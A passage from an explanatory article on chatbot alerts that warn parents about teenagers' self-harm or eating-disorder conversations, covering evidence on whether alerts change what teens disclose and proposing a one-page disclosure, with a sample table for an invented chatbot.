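For some dangers, there is a good case for involving the family. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Engadget that one of the most effective treatments for eating disorders in adolescents relies on parents. She acknowledged that some parents don't help or may be contributing to the problem.

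Teenagers who know what triggers an alert might avoid those subjects. They might also talk more freely about everything else, knowing that mentioning a bad day at school won't alert their parents, but this requires boundaries clear enough to trust. When Engadget asked which conversations about eating disorders would trigger an alert, OpenAI gave no examples and said only that signs of possible "serious self-harm" could lead to an alert.

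No published study seems to have measured whether alerts change what teenagers tell a chatbot. The closest evidence concerns other kinds of control, and most of it suggests that teenagers try to get around them. The Assembly's paper cites a British regulator's finding that 40% of teenagers had taken steps to evade parental supervision. Common Sense Media reports that 44% of teenagers who use AI have had an AI tool blocked or banned, and that 59% of those switched to a personal device. But teenagers have less reason to avoid alerts, because most will never trigger one, while a block affects every user.

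Some teenagers think about who might read their chats. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compares Reddit posts by parents and teenagers about AI companions. Emotional support was the benefit teenagers mentioned most prominently and the use parents saw least. Teenagers also pointed out that using a chatbot like a therapist isn't confidential, a risk parents did not bring up.

There is even less evidence that alerts encourage teenagers to seek help. Nine in ten children in FOSI's survey said they could talk to their parents if something online made them feel unsafe, but that is very different from telling a parent about suicidal thoughts.

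Josh Golin of Fairplay told Engadget that OpenAI should have tried the eating-disorder alerts with a smaller group first, to see whether they led to better outcomes for teenagers. OpenAI could have turned on the alerts for a random half of linked accounts and compared the two halves after a few weeks. Fewer messages about eating disorders in the half with alerts could mean that those teenagers were recovering or that they had stopped confiding in ChatGPT, so researchers would also have to ask the teenagers how they were and whether they had found help elsewhere.

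### A one-page disclosure

In *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), a child-safety expert suggested giving chatbots something like a nutrition label. The expert mainly wanted to remind children that they were talking to an AI, but the format would also suit parent alerts.

A page listing what the alerts leave out would give parents something to act on, unlike a warning that a chatbot can make mistakes. Many parents would never read it, and *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, calls warning labels and disclosures mostly ineffective and prefers controls that parents can easily understand and use. But journalists and testers would also read the page and compare it with what they find.

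The sample page below is for an invented chatbot, with invented figures. It contains no tuning values. An operator could show the same page to teenagers, who have as much interest as their parents in knowing what it covers.

| Safety alerts for parents | |
|---|---|
| **What is covered** | Signs of suicide or self-harm, disordered eating and planned violence. Sadness, bullying and drug use do not lead to an alert. |
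| **What you receive** | A text message and an email with the type of danger, the day and the part of the day. You will not see the chat. Your child gets a notice after you do. |
| **Who reviews** | Trained employees read every flagged chat before an alert goes out, day and night. They may hold back an alert if it could put your child in danger. |
| **When alerts start** | Three hours after you link accounts. Your settings page shows when they are active and lets you send yourself a test message. |
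| **Usual delay** | Half of alerts arrive within 40 minutes, and nine in ten within 3 hours. |
| **Known gaps** | No alerts from voice chats, unlinked accounts or logged-out use. Detection is less reliable in very long chats and in languages other than English. |
| **Measured miss rate** | 18%. In 300 test chats with clear signs of a crisis, 54 led to no alert. The true rate for such chats is probably between 14% and 23%. It may be higher for vague hints, which the test did not include. |
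| **False alarms** | 2 of 300 harmless test chats led to an alert. |
| **Last outside test** | 14 October 2026. The company has changed the alert settings once since then, on 9 November. |
| **What this page leaves out** | The classifier's threshold and instructions, and the rules for sending chats to reviewers, because they could help people avoid detection. An independent auditor has seen them. |
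| **If you hear nothing** | Your child may still be in danger. If you are worried, talk to them or call a crisis line. |
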